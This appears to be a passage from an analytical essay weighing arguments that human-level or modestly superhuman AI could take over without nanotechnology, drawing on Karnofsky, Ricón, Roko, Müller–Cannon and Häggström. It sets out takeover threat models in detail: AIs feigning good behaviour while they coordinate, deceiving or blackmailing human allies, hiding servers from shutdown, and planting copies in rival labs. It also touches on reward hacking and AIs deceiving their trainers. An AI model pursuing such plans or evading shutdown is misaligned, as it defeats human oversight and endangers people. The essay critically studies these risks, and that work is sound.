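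He is less conservative about the compute needed to run a copy, which he sets at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate to fit a world in which human-level AI arrives as early as 2036. Using her estimate for that figure alone would reduce the population to about 32 million. Karnofsky correctly notes that using her central estimates throughout would give him more copies, because the training figure would rise even further. But the result depends heavily on the ratio of training compute to running compute, and nobody had been able to measure either.

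Readers of the essay also asked how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked. If they didn't, he argued, computing power would soon be cheap enough for someone else to pay for both the training and the copies.

### Somewhere safe from the off switch

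Even hundreds of millions of AIs would have a serious weakness if they ran on a company's servers, because the company could turn the servers off. Karnofsky thinks this would hinder them but should not reassure us much, and he discusses in a long appendix how they might get around it.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, AIs get most of their power because people give it to them. AI is profitable, so companies run vast numbers of AIs and let them help make management decisions and control vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a revolution, when people avoid isolated, hopeless attacks on the government and wait until enough of them are ready to rise up at once. A few AIs are caught stealing or lying, but people keep using AI.

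The AIs then need what he calls a headquarters, property where they can run servers and build equipment without interference. They might recruit human allies by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by truthfully promising them better treatment after the takeover. The allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, making the headquarters hard for the authorities to detect. Or the AIs might exploit security holes in their own company's systems to use its server farm for themselves while appearing to work for the company.

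The AIs could use a headquarters to make money, buy more computing power and build factories. They could also acquire enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. When these AIs tried to take over, AIs working for humans elsewhere could join them or stop doing useful work.

Karnofsky also thinks it might be worse if people were careful and ran only a few human-level AIs, because a lot of computing power would then be unused. The researcher Carl Shulman calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself could hire a few people, start trading and rent more machines, and from outside this might look like an ordinary investment firm.

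### Weaker assumptions or different ones

Karnofsky's argument replaces the assumption of superintelligence with several others. It requires a huge number of AIs that can coordinate without humans noticing. Most of them must want the same thing, at humanity's expense, and some must find a place where nobody can shut them down.

The superintelligence scenario also requires hostile intent and safety from shutdown, but both conditions are easier to meet. Only one system has to be hostile, and a system far cleverer than its guards is more likely to get past them. Karnofsky's AIs are no cleverer than the people watching them, and any one of the millions in a conspiracy could expose it. His argument therefore assumes less about what any one AI can do but more about how the AIs behave as a group.

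This is still an improvement for a skeptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible, because all the new assumptions describe things that could happen. The large number of AIs is the easiest to grant, since anyone can copy software. Coordination is harder to grant. Karnofsky says only that the AIs might email each other, which explains how they could communicate but not why they would trust each other.

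One commenter suggested that even a small difference between the goals of two powerful AIs could make their cooperation break down. Karnofsky answered that he didn't know whether AIs would share many goals or find each other easier to deal with than humans, but that the chance seemed reasonably high if developers built them all by very similar processes. The case is strongest for copies of one model, which have the same goals in at least one sense. Copies will work together easily if they all want the same state of the world, such as more factories, but much less easily if each wants a high score for itself.

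Karnofsky's argument depends most on the AIs' shared hostility to humans. Skeptics say that many companies and governments will have AI, and that these AIs will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against humans, because only the total strength of each side then matters. But in the interview he describes a good outcome with the same huge number of human-level AIs, which differs from the takeover because most of the copies are on the humans' side. The AIs do the equivalent of thousands of years of safety research in a few months, and the safe ones outnumber the dangerous ones and restrain them, much as law-abiding people restrain criminals.

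But a takeover wouldn't require every copy to work on it full time. Suppose that the 317 million copies do their jobs well enough to avoid suspicion and each diverts 1 percent of its effort to the takeover. That equals about 3 million copies working on it full time, which by Karnofsky's comparison is at least the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves.

### A feedback loop after all

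Karnofsky says that the danger comes from an AI population "in the same ballpark" as humanity's or larger, and he calls the several hundred million a starting point. Three hundred million AIs would be far fewer than the number of humans, and India has not taken over the world with several times that population. The AIs could increase their numbers by earning money and renting more machines. They could also research how to run more copies on the same machines, and the additional copies would do more research. He writes that this could lead to a feedback loop and explosive growth.

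Karnofsky's loop comes close to recursive self-improvement, one of the ideas that make skeptics stop listening. It differs from the classic version in producing more AIs rather than cleverer ones, but it is hard to believe that hundreds of millions of AIs doing AI research would make AI cheaper without also making it better.

Whether such a loop explodes depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that all the copies work on it and take a year to halve the cost of running a copy, which doubles their population. If each halving takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the larger population will finish the second in nine months, and the third will take less than seven. But if each takes three times as much, the second will take a year and a half and the third more than two years. The loop speeds up only if each halving takes less than twice as much research as the last, and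 Karnofsky doesn't estimate how much more it would take.

Karnofsky may not need the loop to reach his numbers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a population of 317 million would pass 8 billion in a little over two and a half years with no help from AI researchers. This requires no breakthrough, but it assumes that the AIs keep their share of the world's machines, which would take a lot of money.

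The loop matters more for how urgent the problem is. In the interview, Karnofsky says he expects AI to go from near-human to very powerful within months or years, and that the situation would be a lot less scary without such rapid change. If people could adapt as events unfolded, he would be tempted to work on other problems. Much of his case for preparing now therefore depends on a fast takeoff, although his claim that human-level AIs could win does not.

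### Whether more researchers mean faster research

In a critique of Karnofsky, Cotra and Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, James Fodor doubts that adding minds speeds up science much. The number of academic papers published per year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but he sees no clear sign that scientific or economic progress has sped up. Changes in population also do not explain the end of the Islamic Golden Age or the start of the Scientific Revolution in Europe. He suspects that institutions, instruments and data often limit progress more than the supply of clever people does.

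Weapons take even longer, because someone has to build and test them. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out. An AI developing a lethal microbe would need years of laboratory work to be sure that the microbe would work the first time.

Fodor was also skeptical about the human allies. Napoleon and Hitler won followers largely through their presence and speeches, and an AI that communicates by text or video may not inspire that kind of loyalty. It would depend on any human front man it used, and a government could freeze the accounts it used for bribes. Vladimir Putin has far more power than a new AI would, and still has trouble imposing his will on his neighbors.

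One commenter replied that a very intelligent AI could need far fewer experiments, just as a practiced speedrunner finishes a video game much faster than a good ordinary player. This may be a fair defense of Yudkowsky, but Karnofsky can't use it, because he assumes his AIs are no smarter than people. Having more AIs doesn't make up for this. A million scientists with enough laboratories can run more experiments at once than a thousand can, but a year-long drug trial still takes a year. Fodor's objection is therefore stronger against the argument that assumes only human-level AI than against the one that assumes superintelligence.

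Karnofsky could also reply that his AIs can wait, so fifteen years need not be a problem for them. They may not need new weapons, because in his main scenario humans have already put them in charge of drones and computer networks. The commenter also pointed out that many people have ruled without an official title, and that AIs which have chatted with millions of people will have had plenty of practice at handling people.

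Each of these replies has a weakness. AIs that wait for years risk being replaced by newer models, and a hostile one may attack too soon, as titotal's simulation suggests. If the AIs win with weapons that humans handed over, the argument also depends on how much humans choose to hand over. Fodor's examples are good evidence that human-level AIs would be slow and that the first few hundred million of them could not defeat humanity by thinking alone, though they do not refute the possibility of takeover.

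### Rival governments

Karnofsky says almost nothing about the world in which his AIs appear. A LessWrong writer tried to describe that world and found it much messier than the essay suggests.

The writer expected a government, most likely in the United States or China, to pay for the project and direct it, because training would be so expensive. At 2021 prices of a dollar per 10^17 FLOP, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would cost 10 trillion dollars, a tenth of the world's annual output. The writer reports that computing costs halve every two and a half to four years. At that rate, the run would cost between about 160 and 740 billion dollars by 2036, which is still a great deal for a company.

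A government in a race might want its AIs to run mines, satellites and drones rather than do the open-ended research Karnofsky imagines. It would have perhaps six months to two years before a rival caught up, and the rival might attack first to prevent a permanent defeat. Nobody knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving in a single year. For example, a manager at a trading firm who suddenly received a million recruits would have to write job descriptions and create a hierarchy before the recruits could do anything useful.

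These are good objections to the details, but several of them, if right, would make a takeover easier. A government that feared sabotage would put its AIs in a hardened site with its own power supply and a small, isolated staff. That site would be very nearly the headquarters Karnofsky describes, and the AIs would not have to trick anyone into building it. A country behind in the race would also have a strong incentive to skimp on safety. The writer concluded that takeover was still plausible and did not particularly require hundreds of millions of copies.

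Private companies have also spent more than Karnofsky expected. According to Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centers. The two blocs are also far from equal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10 percent in China. If those proportions last, AIs in the United States would have most of the computing power, and a takeover would not require American and Chinese AIs to cooperate.

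### The comparison with corporations

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the usual reasoning about existential risk from AI would also apply to corporations. A corporation pursues goals, and nobody knows how to make those goals exactly the ones humanity would want. A corporation that pursues only revenue could gather power and do great harm. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual. The same reasoning therefore implies that they will soon take control of the future from humanity. Corporations cause real problems, but people do not generally regard them as a threat to human existence.

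She is criticizing the argument from superhuman AI, but the comparison fits Karnofsky's version even better, because he describes the number of AIs as a multiple of Google's workforce. If a hundred thousand skilled people with a shared purpose do not overpower humanity, readers can reasonably ask what changes when there are a thousand times as many.

Grace anticipates the answers that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, and that corporations may not be smart enough or may not pursue their goals coherently enough. She replies that if an argument about AI relies on such differences, it has to state them.

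Karnofsky says that his AIs need few human members, and he stipulates that they coordinate. Google's employees have families, live under the law and would mostly refuse to help Google kill people, while a company staffed by copies of one hostile AI would have no such employees. Size also matters, because no corporation has nearly as many workers as the rest of the world combined. The comparison with corporations therefore does not refute Karnofsky, but it does show that large numbers and human skill are not dangerous by themselves, and that his argument depends on the AIs being willing to do what human employees would refuse to do.

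In other respects Grace's essay supports Karnofsky's approach. She argues that humans owe their power mainly to cooperation and to knowledge accumulated over generations. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. She therefore doubts that one AI somewhat smarter than a person could outdo a whole society. But Karnofsky's argument involves a population of AIs the size of a society, and she accepts that a large enough group of AIs could make great progress.

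But she adds that people also get power from what society lets them do, such as own property, sign contracts, vote and collect wages. If an AI can do none of these things, its owners keep the proceeds of its work, and it may stay poor however productive it is. Karnofsky's answer is that a human ally could sign the lease, which again raises Fodor's question of how many such allies an AI could find and keep.

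### The premises in 2026

The premise about numbers has held up best. Li and Bye estimated how many AI agents the world could soon run, counting each continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding assistants as one agent. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can support. Running nonstop, agents that use the best current models could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because a nonstop agent works 4.2 times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week, that equals about 33 million to 167 million agents running at any one time.

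With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the upper bound. Li and Bye relate their estimates to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described, although the estimates measure hours of work rather than the agents' ability.

So the hardware for an AI population of roughly the size Karnofsky described should exist about nine years before his date of 2036. Contrary to his assumption, it will not all belong to one developer. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, though OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share.

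The computing power to run so many copies is also coming from machines that serve customers, rather than from the training machines in his footnote. Epoch AI lists the training of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run, which is a two-thousandth of what Karnofsky assumed. At his figure of 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy, that much computation would run only about 158,000 copies for a year, roughly the staff of one large technology company. If human-level AI came out of a run of that size, the training machines alone could not run the population he describes. But companies have built far more capacity to serve their customers. By Epoch AI's figures, the Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips that existed at the end of 2025 had a combined peak speed of about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP per second, enough for 420 million copies at 10^14 each. Real systems run well below peak speed,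 and nobody knows whether 10^14 is the right figure for a human-level AI. Still, his estimate holds, even though the reasoning behind it describes the industry badly.

These machines are already in use. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to supply it, and warns of a shortage. This makes Karnofsky's dry tinder scenario less likely, because an AI that wanted to copy itself in secret would have to outbid paying customers or take machines away from them, and the customers would probably notice. It also means the world is heading for his main scenario, in which people create the AI population themselves and put it to work.

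New evidence also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that reasonably competent attackers could find holes in most systems. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. However, polls in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Breaking into a browser is also much easier than holding a server farm for months while its owners look for the intruder.

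Downloadable models are also harder to shut off. Once a developer has published one, no company can shut down every copy, so a hostile model would not have to escape. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models are six to seven months behind the best private ones in hacking ability. A government could still raid the data centers running most of the copies, but it would first have to find them.

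None of this shows that the AIs would share a goal or turn on humanity together. The evidence about chips and browser attacks concerns what a population of AIs could do, and Karnofsky's essay simply assumes that they would be hostile.

The phrase "human-level" has held up less well than the numbers, because it suggests a single scale on which AI passes people at one point. In August 2026, 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Epoch AI's indexes also rank models differently by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics in September, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 remained ahead of it in software engineering. An average of an AI's abilities across subjects is therefore of little use in judging whether it could take over.

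The takeover Karnofsky describes would require AIs to break into computers, earn money, manage human allies, keep a secret and plan for years. These are different skills, and brilliance at mathematics would not make up for failing to keep the secret. By the time AI is as good as a capable person at the hardest of them, it will probably be far better than any person at some of the others. AIs with human-level ability at everything, like Karnofsky's, may therefore never exist. His conclusion can still serve as a lower bound, provided that the real AIs are at least as good as his at everything the plan requires and that greater ability never lowers their chance of winning.

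## Ricón's case with the speculative technologies removed

Karnofsky's AIs have ordinary abilities and overwhelming numbers, while the AI in José Luis Ricón's essay, published on Nintil the same year, has speed as its main advantage. Ricón noticed that writers on AI risk discussed at length how AI might come to have the wrong goals, but said much less about how it would win. They often just pointed to nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement or superhuman manipulation. He suspected physical limits would get in the way of these, so he asked how much danger would be left if the technological pessimists were right.

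Ricón's AI descends from today's language models and runs on similar chips. It can improve itself a little, but it starts close to the best that anyone can build. It can design new weapons, but only ones that a present-day engineer would recognize. It still has three advantages over people: it reacts quickly, it knows all public data and forgets nothing, and it can work out plans too complicated for humans to prepare in a reasonable time.

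### Premises a reader already accepts

Ricón's rule that an argument should use as few premises as possible is about logic. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he added that the premises have to be more plausible than the conclusion, a rule that is more about readers.

If a set of premises implies that AI could defeat humanity, that conclusion is at least as probable as the premises all being true. A reader who gives the conclusion 5 percent, and gives the premises together 2 percent because they include nanotechnology, has no reason to change their mind. But if the reader gives 30 percent to a different set of premises that implies the same conclusion, they have to either raise the 5 percent to at least 30 or lower their estimate for the premises.

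Telling this reader to study Drexler's *Nanosystems* doesn't help much. Ricón points out that most people reasonably dismiss homeopathy without reading its journals, because they don't expect to find anything there that would change their minds. He also suspects that people's professions affect how they react. Mathematicians, philosophers and programmers are used to being able to have whatever they can think of, while engineers like himself expect a machine to be hard to build even if no law of physics forbids it.

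The forum discussion began with a newcomer who had looked up AI risk online and found the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips, and a superintelligence that improves itself explosively. These ideas seemed too stupid to think about, so the newcomer didn't weigh the arguments. Ricón's essay made the newcomer reconsider because it started from things most people already believe: computers are fast, store a lot of data, and beat the best humans at chess and Go.

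One person replied that they had seen few people in AI safety use the extreme arguments in outreach, though they admitted that their experience was very limited. The arguments they had seen were more abstract, typically that we are building machines vastly more intelligent than ourselves and may not be able to control them. The newcomer acknowledged that their own introduction to the subject, which was entirely online, might be unusual. But the abstract argument leaves out the nanotechnology and still assumes vastly more intelligent machines, so anyone who doubts that such machines are possible will still object to it. Neither person had measured how often either kind of argument works.

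### A very fast Google

Ricón's minimum dangerous system is an imaginary version of Google. The real company wastes much of its effort because each employee can do only a few jobs, nobody can remember the whole codebase, and people have to meet to agree on anything. In the imaginary version, all the employees can share thoughts, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster. Ricón calls this the Google Borg and thinks it could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time. The telepathy is only an analogy. Ricón sees little difference between a single AI and a group of AIs that want the same thing, so one program could do the work of the whole company.

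Google has more than 100,000 employees, so the Borg does at least as much thinking as 10 million people. That is about a thirtieth of Karnofsky's 317 million copies. But the Borg can do a year of one person's reasoning in less than four days, which adding more copies at normal speed would not achieve.

Greater speed has the same limit that Fodor saw in greater numbers, and Ricón accepts that experiments take time however fast the AI thinks. If a project's time is split equally between thinking and experiments, thinking 100 times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. Ricón answers that the AI could use a false identity to hire people for the research. This would be slower than an intelligence explosion, but perhaps nobody would notice until it was too late.

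### How the AI might win

The essay's vignettes describe what such a system might try. It might search stolen records for people with access to important weapons and then spy on them. It might attack military commanders with drones, pay strangers to carry out tasks, or tamper with military equipment while contractors are building it.

In the longest sketch, the AI sets up a company and poses as its founder, a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots. It hires someone to represent the company in person. Once the robots are good enough, they can run the factory without people.

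Ricón sees several ways this could go wrong. The employees might wonder how so few people get so much done, and someone would eventually notice a factory full of robots with human abilities. In the end, the AI would also need something like anti-aircraft weapons to defend its factories.

Ricón concludes that without nanotechnology, AI needs either human cooperation or a large number of general-purpose robots. He isn't sure that anyone could develop great robots without trial and error and experts on site. An AI that relies on human workers has a good reason not to kill them, which gives people some protection at first.

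Some writers think it is pointless to work out such details. Yudkowsky has argued that we can be confident a very intelligent system will reach its goal even if we don't know how, just as we can predict that a strong Go program will beat us even if we can't predict its moves. If so, ruling out any particular plan doesn't show that we are safe. Ricón accepts this argument for software but not for society. Attackers do find routes into software that nobody expected. In 2021, for example, researchers learned that spies had taken over phones by building a small computer out of the instructions for decoding an image. But when one writer imagined an AI starting a civil war in Brazil through a chain of events that began with throwing cupcakes at a puppy, Ricón was very skeptical that anyone could predict the world that well.

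The sketches are therefore useful as a list of things to defend against, but they are weaker evidence that the AI would win, because Ricón doesn't follow any of them through to the defeat of a government that fights back.

### How much superintelligence is left

Ricón defines his AI as an agent whose model of the world is "vastly more accurate than that of a human", at least in whatever matters for competing over resources. He also tells readers to imagine a system that can do any mental task any living person can, but 100 times faster and with better planning.

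This AI is well above human level. It would have the skills of the best lawyer, the best programmer and the best general, and would beat each of them at any task with a deadline. It falls short of the usual picture of superintelligence mainly because a brilliant person with enough time might be able to reach any idea it has. A skeptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible might fairly object that Ricón has removed the speculative technologies from the standard story but still assumes an AI with much of a superintelligence's ability.

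The definition also conflicts with what Ricón says elsewhere. In a reply to the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who thinks that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, he writes that AI would predict large social processes about as well as a very smart human with good software. Those processes include politics and war, which surely matter for competing over resources, so such an AI would not have a vastly better model of everything that matters.

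The weaker description is probably enough for most of the vignettes. Posing as a founder takes patience and the skill of a good con artist, and finding one name in millions of stolen records takes memory. The essay would lose little by dropping "vastly more accurate", and skeptics would find it harder to reject.

Superior planning is the hardest of the three advantages to judge. The newcomer on the forum accepted it because computers win at chess and Go, but those games have fixed rules and a program can practice by playing millions of them. Ricón thinks uncanny strategies are plausible in games and code but not in society. He notes that Hitler's rise depended on German anger about the First World War and that an opponent's move could have stopped it. However skilled, a leader could not have persuaded the Germans of the time to care only about making paperclips.

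Ricón argues that a small advantage can still decide a contest. An investor who does 1 percent better than the market every year can become very rich. A small advantage matters most when there are many rounds and one bad result doesn't matter much, but an AI attempting a takeover may get only one round.

### Reviewers who thought the AI was too weak

Several people who reviewed the essay before Ricón published it thought he had underestimated the AI. He had argued that it could not easily spread over the internet, because a large model doesn't fit on ordinary computers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, needs about 350 gigabytes of memory. The AI could therefore run well only in large data centers, and if a handful of companies kept theirs secure, people would have a good chance of stopping it.

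Carl Shulman replied that spreading the work over many machines was more practical than Ricón thought, and that an AI could seize a large part of a data center without the owners noticing. Another reviewer, Niccolò Zanichelli, mentioned a simulation in which training a large model on machines in eight cities on three continents took at most 3.5 times as long as usual. Others pointed out that developers keep finding ways to make models smaller. Ricón admitted that he could be wrong if a model could shrink enough to run on unprotected servers. His position has weakened since then, because anyone with suitable chips can now run a capable downloadable model.

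Shulman also expected the AI to have other sources of power, such as online businesses and a strong moral case for being given human rights, and he thought it would use military equipment more efficiently than people do. Ricón agreed about the equipment, and about the related danger that armies might hand some of their weapons to simpler AI systems years before the dangerous AI arrived. He wrote that hacking a robot army might be easier than hacking people's brains, which is hard. But he doubted that most people would grant rights to an AI that no human seemed to control.

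Ricón made a similar point about memory against Karnofsky, whose estimate of several hundred million copies counted only arithmetic. According to Ricón, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1,024 chips. By arithmetic alone, those chips could run about 125,000 copies, each producing roughly a word per second. (His own figures actually give about 86,000.) But each chip holds at most 32 gigabytes, so the number of complete copies that fit in memory at once is only

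1,024 × 32 ÷ 350 ≈ 94.

He was willing to multiply this by 100 to allow for better engineering, which still gives fewer than 10,000.

Memory is a limit, but this calculation exaggerates it. One loaded copy of a model can handle many conversations at once, and each extra conversation needs only its own working memory. Li and Bye's estimate for 2027, which started from memory shipments, still came to tens of millions of agents.

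Ricón didn't think the number of AIs mattered much. He agreed with the essence of Karnofsky's essay but would have dropped the large population and relied on speed, memory and planning. His single system may seem more believable to skeptics who doubt that millions of AIs could keep a conspiracy secret, but those who doubt that a machine could plan far better than people may prefer Karnofsky's version.

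### A likelier scenario and a different remedy

Ricón writes that the restricted scenario seems more likely to him than a fast takeoff that ends in nanobots, so he isn't making his case as a concession. He also thinks a self-improving AI would be more dangerous, which is compatible because such an AI may be much less likely to exist. To use invented numbers, if an AI like the one in his scenario has a 40 percent chance of existing and a 10 percent chance of taking over if it exists, the overall chance of takeover is 4 percent. If an AI with nanobots has a 2 percent chance of existing and a 90 percent chance of taking over if it exists, the overall chance is only 1.8 percent.

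So Ricón was not holding back a stronger claim, and the scenario he presented to skeptics was close to the one he worried about himself. That scenario also led him to the unusual recommendation of making society resilient to dangerous AI. He was at least as optimistic about this as about making AI that surely does no harm, and he thought the field had neglected resilience.

The chance of a takeover is the chance that an AI tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it does. Safety research mostly makes an AI less likely to try. If the AI has to break into data centers, hire people and order supplies from laboratories, then better computer security, stricter biosecurity and cooperation among the owners of large computers make it less likely to succeed. Those measures would do very little against an AI that invents nanotechnology overnight.

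Ivan Vendrov, one of the reviewers, compared this to making self-driving cars safe by building taller highway barriers. He thought that protecting all of society would cost far more than improving the AI. Ricón called his own claim a bit of a hot take, and agreed that it makes sense to fix the AI first if you can. But he wanted resilience as well, because somebody might build a harmful AI on purpose, and because if a misaligned AI could easily take over the world, an obedient one could do the same for its owner.

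The first of these reasons mattered more to Ricón because he doubted that ordinary training would produce a hostile AI by accident. Ajeya Cotra had argued that an AI trained with human feedback would come to understand its own situation and deceive its trainers. Ricón thought an AI could know everything about machine learning without realizing that it was a machine learning model itself. Shulman sent him examples of AI systems that had found unintended ways to earn reward, and saw no fundamental difference between these and an AI that interferes with how people give it rewards. Ricón thought the two were fundamentally different, and asked for an outsider to clarify the dispute.

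If Shulman and Cotra are right, an AI could develop the hostile goal that Ricón simply assumes without anyone wanting it to, and making AI safe is more urgent than he thought. If AI soon far exceeds the abilities he allowed it, better defenses may only delay the outcome. In either case, a reader who took the restricted scenario as a complete account of the danger would spend too much on resilience.

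### Roko's reply to three skeptics

In April 2023, a blogger called Roko made a similar argument in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the science writer Michael Shermer and the economist Noah Smith had each said that they couldn't see how current AI, or anything like it, would lead to human extinction. Roko (2023) replied to them that AI needed no "magical" technology. The title contrasts Skynet, the AI that wages war on humans in the *Terminator* films, with Stuxnet, a real computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing the technicians false readings.

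In Roko's story, an AI advises the company that runs it and keeps that company steadily ahead of its rivals. The AI secretly installs copies of itself in the rivals' systems, so it controls all the leading laboratories while people think the laboratories are competing. Competition pushes governments and companies to let robots run their economies and armies. By the time the AI attacks, people depend on it even to tell them what is happening. Roko thinks automating the economy is the hard part for the AI, because killing everyone would be easy after that. These events could take twenty years.

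Roko compares the AI's victory to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which the Spanish won through ordinary battles and sieges, with a few large advantages. Humans have also killed about 80 percent of chimpanzees in a century, mostly unintentionally.

But Roko assumes a "vastly superhuman" AI from the start. In the notation used for Yudkowsky's bound, this is W(superintelligence, roughly existing technology), which removes the nanotechnology but keeps the superintelligence. The argument is therefore relevant to a skeptic who accepts superintelligence and wonders what it could do without a body. As one commenter pointed out, Aaronson had asked about GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so the argument doesn't answer his question.

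Another commenter thought the story supported a different policy from the one Roko wanted. If the AI needs robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, governments could regulate those instead of intelligence. On this view, the AI can't complete its takeover as long as humans control the dangerous equipment or other AIs defend them. This argument is close to Ricón's case for resilience and has the same weakness. Roko's AI gets the equipment because people hand it over, and the commenter conceded that an AI might be persuasive enough to make human control impossible.

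Two of Roko's three skeptics have since become much more worried, but neither credits an argument like Roko's. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization. The news convinced him, including reports of AI agents breaking out of containment and of an AI proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. He said people no longer had to believe in "arguments and extrapolations". This news was also evidence that AI would not stay at the modest level assumed in weak-assumption arguments.

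Smith changed his mind after seeing AI agents write and run software on their own. In 2023 he had thought language models could only talk to people. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith (2026) still expects AI to need humans in the physical world for years, and still thinks an AI capable of doing without humans would prefer peaceful coexistence. His main fear is a person who orders an obedient AI to create a deadly virus.

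In an interview with Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10 percent, roughly ten times his earlier figure. He reached this estimate partly by pressing chatbots until they raised their own from 1.5 percent, so it deserves little weight. He blamed his earlier calm on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, because thinking about the superintelligence they described had distracted him from more likely dangers.

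Smith advised Shapira to frighten policymakers about bioterrorism first, and to bring up superintelligence only if that worked. Governments, he said, act only on dangers that resemble something they have already seen. But in Smith's milder scenario the AI does what it is told, unlike the AI in Ricón's and Roko's. A government that prepared only for Smith's terrorist might secure its laboratories and make AI refuse to help with viruses, and still do nothing about an AI with goals of its own.

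## The charge that the argument shifts between a weak and a strong claim

Smith advised Shapira to open with one danger and save the other for listeners who were already worried. Some critics suspect that writers on AI risk do something similar less openly, defending a modest claim and then drawing a conclusion that depends on a bolder one.

In the most careful academic version of the charge, the shift happens inside a single word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

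1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The argument depends on it because a superintelligence certain to be good would not threaten anyone, even if nobody could control it.

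The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept the two premises but object that "intelligence" must mean something different in each for both to be true. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, but to a greater degree. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

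They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals and change them, and someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that this was a strange way to live. A mind far better than ours at almost everything should be able to do the same.

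If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human but is no threat, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to realize that it could play better with more electricity and couldn't play at all if someone turned it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who decides which battles matter and may lose one on purpose to win the war. They see no reason why an AI that can consider its situation this broadly would not also consider whether winning is worth killing everyone.

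Critics give the example of an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. On the standard view, it can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but it can't arrive at the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go. The critics find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe Müller and Cannon's paper as one of the few scholarly works to oppose the case for existential risk from AI. But Müller and Cannon do not claim that AI is safe. They think very capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

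### Thinking about a goal and giving it up

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied within months that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues that an AI can reflect on its goals, but can only compare them by the standard of the goal it already has. If an AI that wants paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead, it will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep its current goal. It would change only in unusual cases, such as when a stronger AI offers it a huge number of paperclips for switching and threatens to destroy it if it refuses.

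Häggström also answers the complaint about arbitrary lines. Intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs, so a very intelligent AI would be less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. But to an agent that cares only about Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", and in that sense the claim that killing everyone is bad is false if doing so doesn't reduce the agent's wins.

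Häggström admits that this assumes there is no other sense of "bad" that would motivate the AI. If there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and if knowing them would compel it to act on them, then the paperclip maximizer would abandon its goal of making paperclips. Häggström doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. He thinks this possibility lowers the risk without removing it, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at roughly 10 percent. Objective morality might not save us either. Bostrom has pointed out that if pleasure is the only good, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace humans with something that feels more of it.

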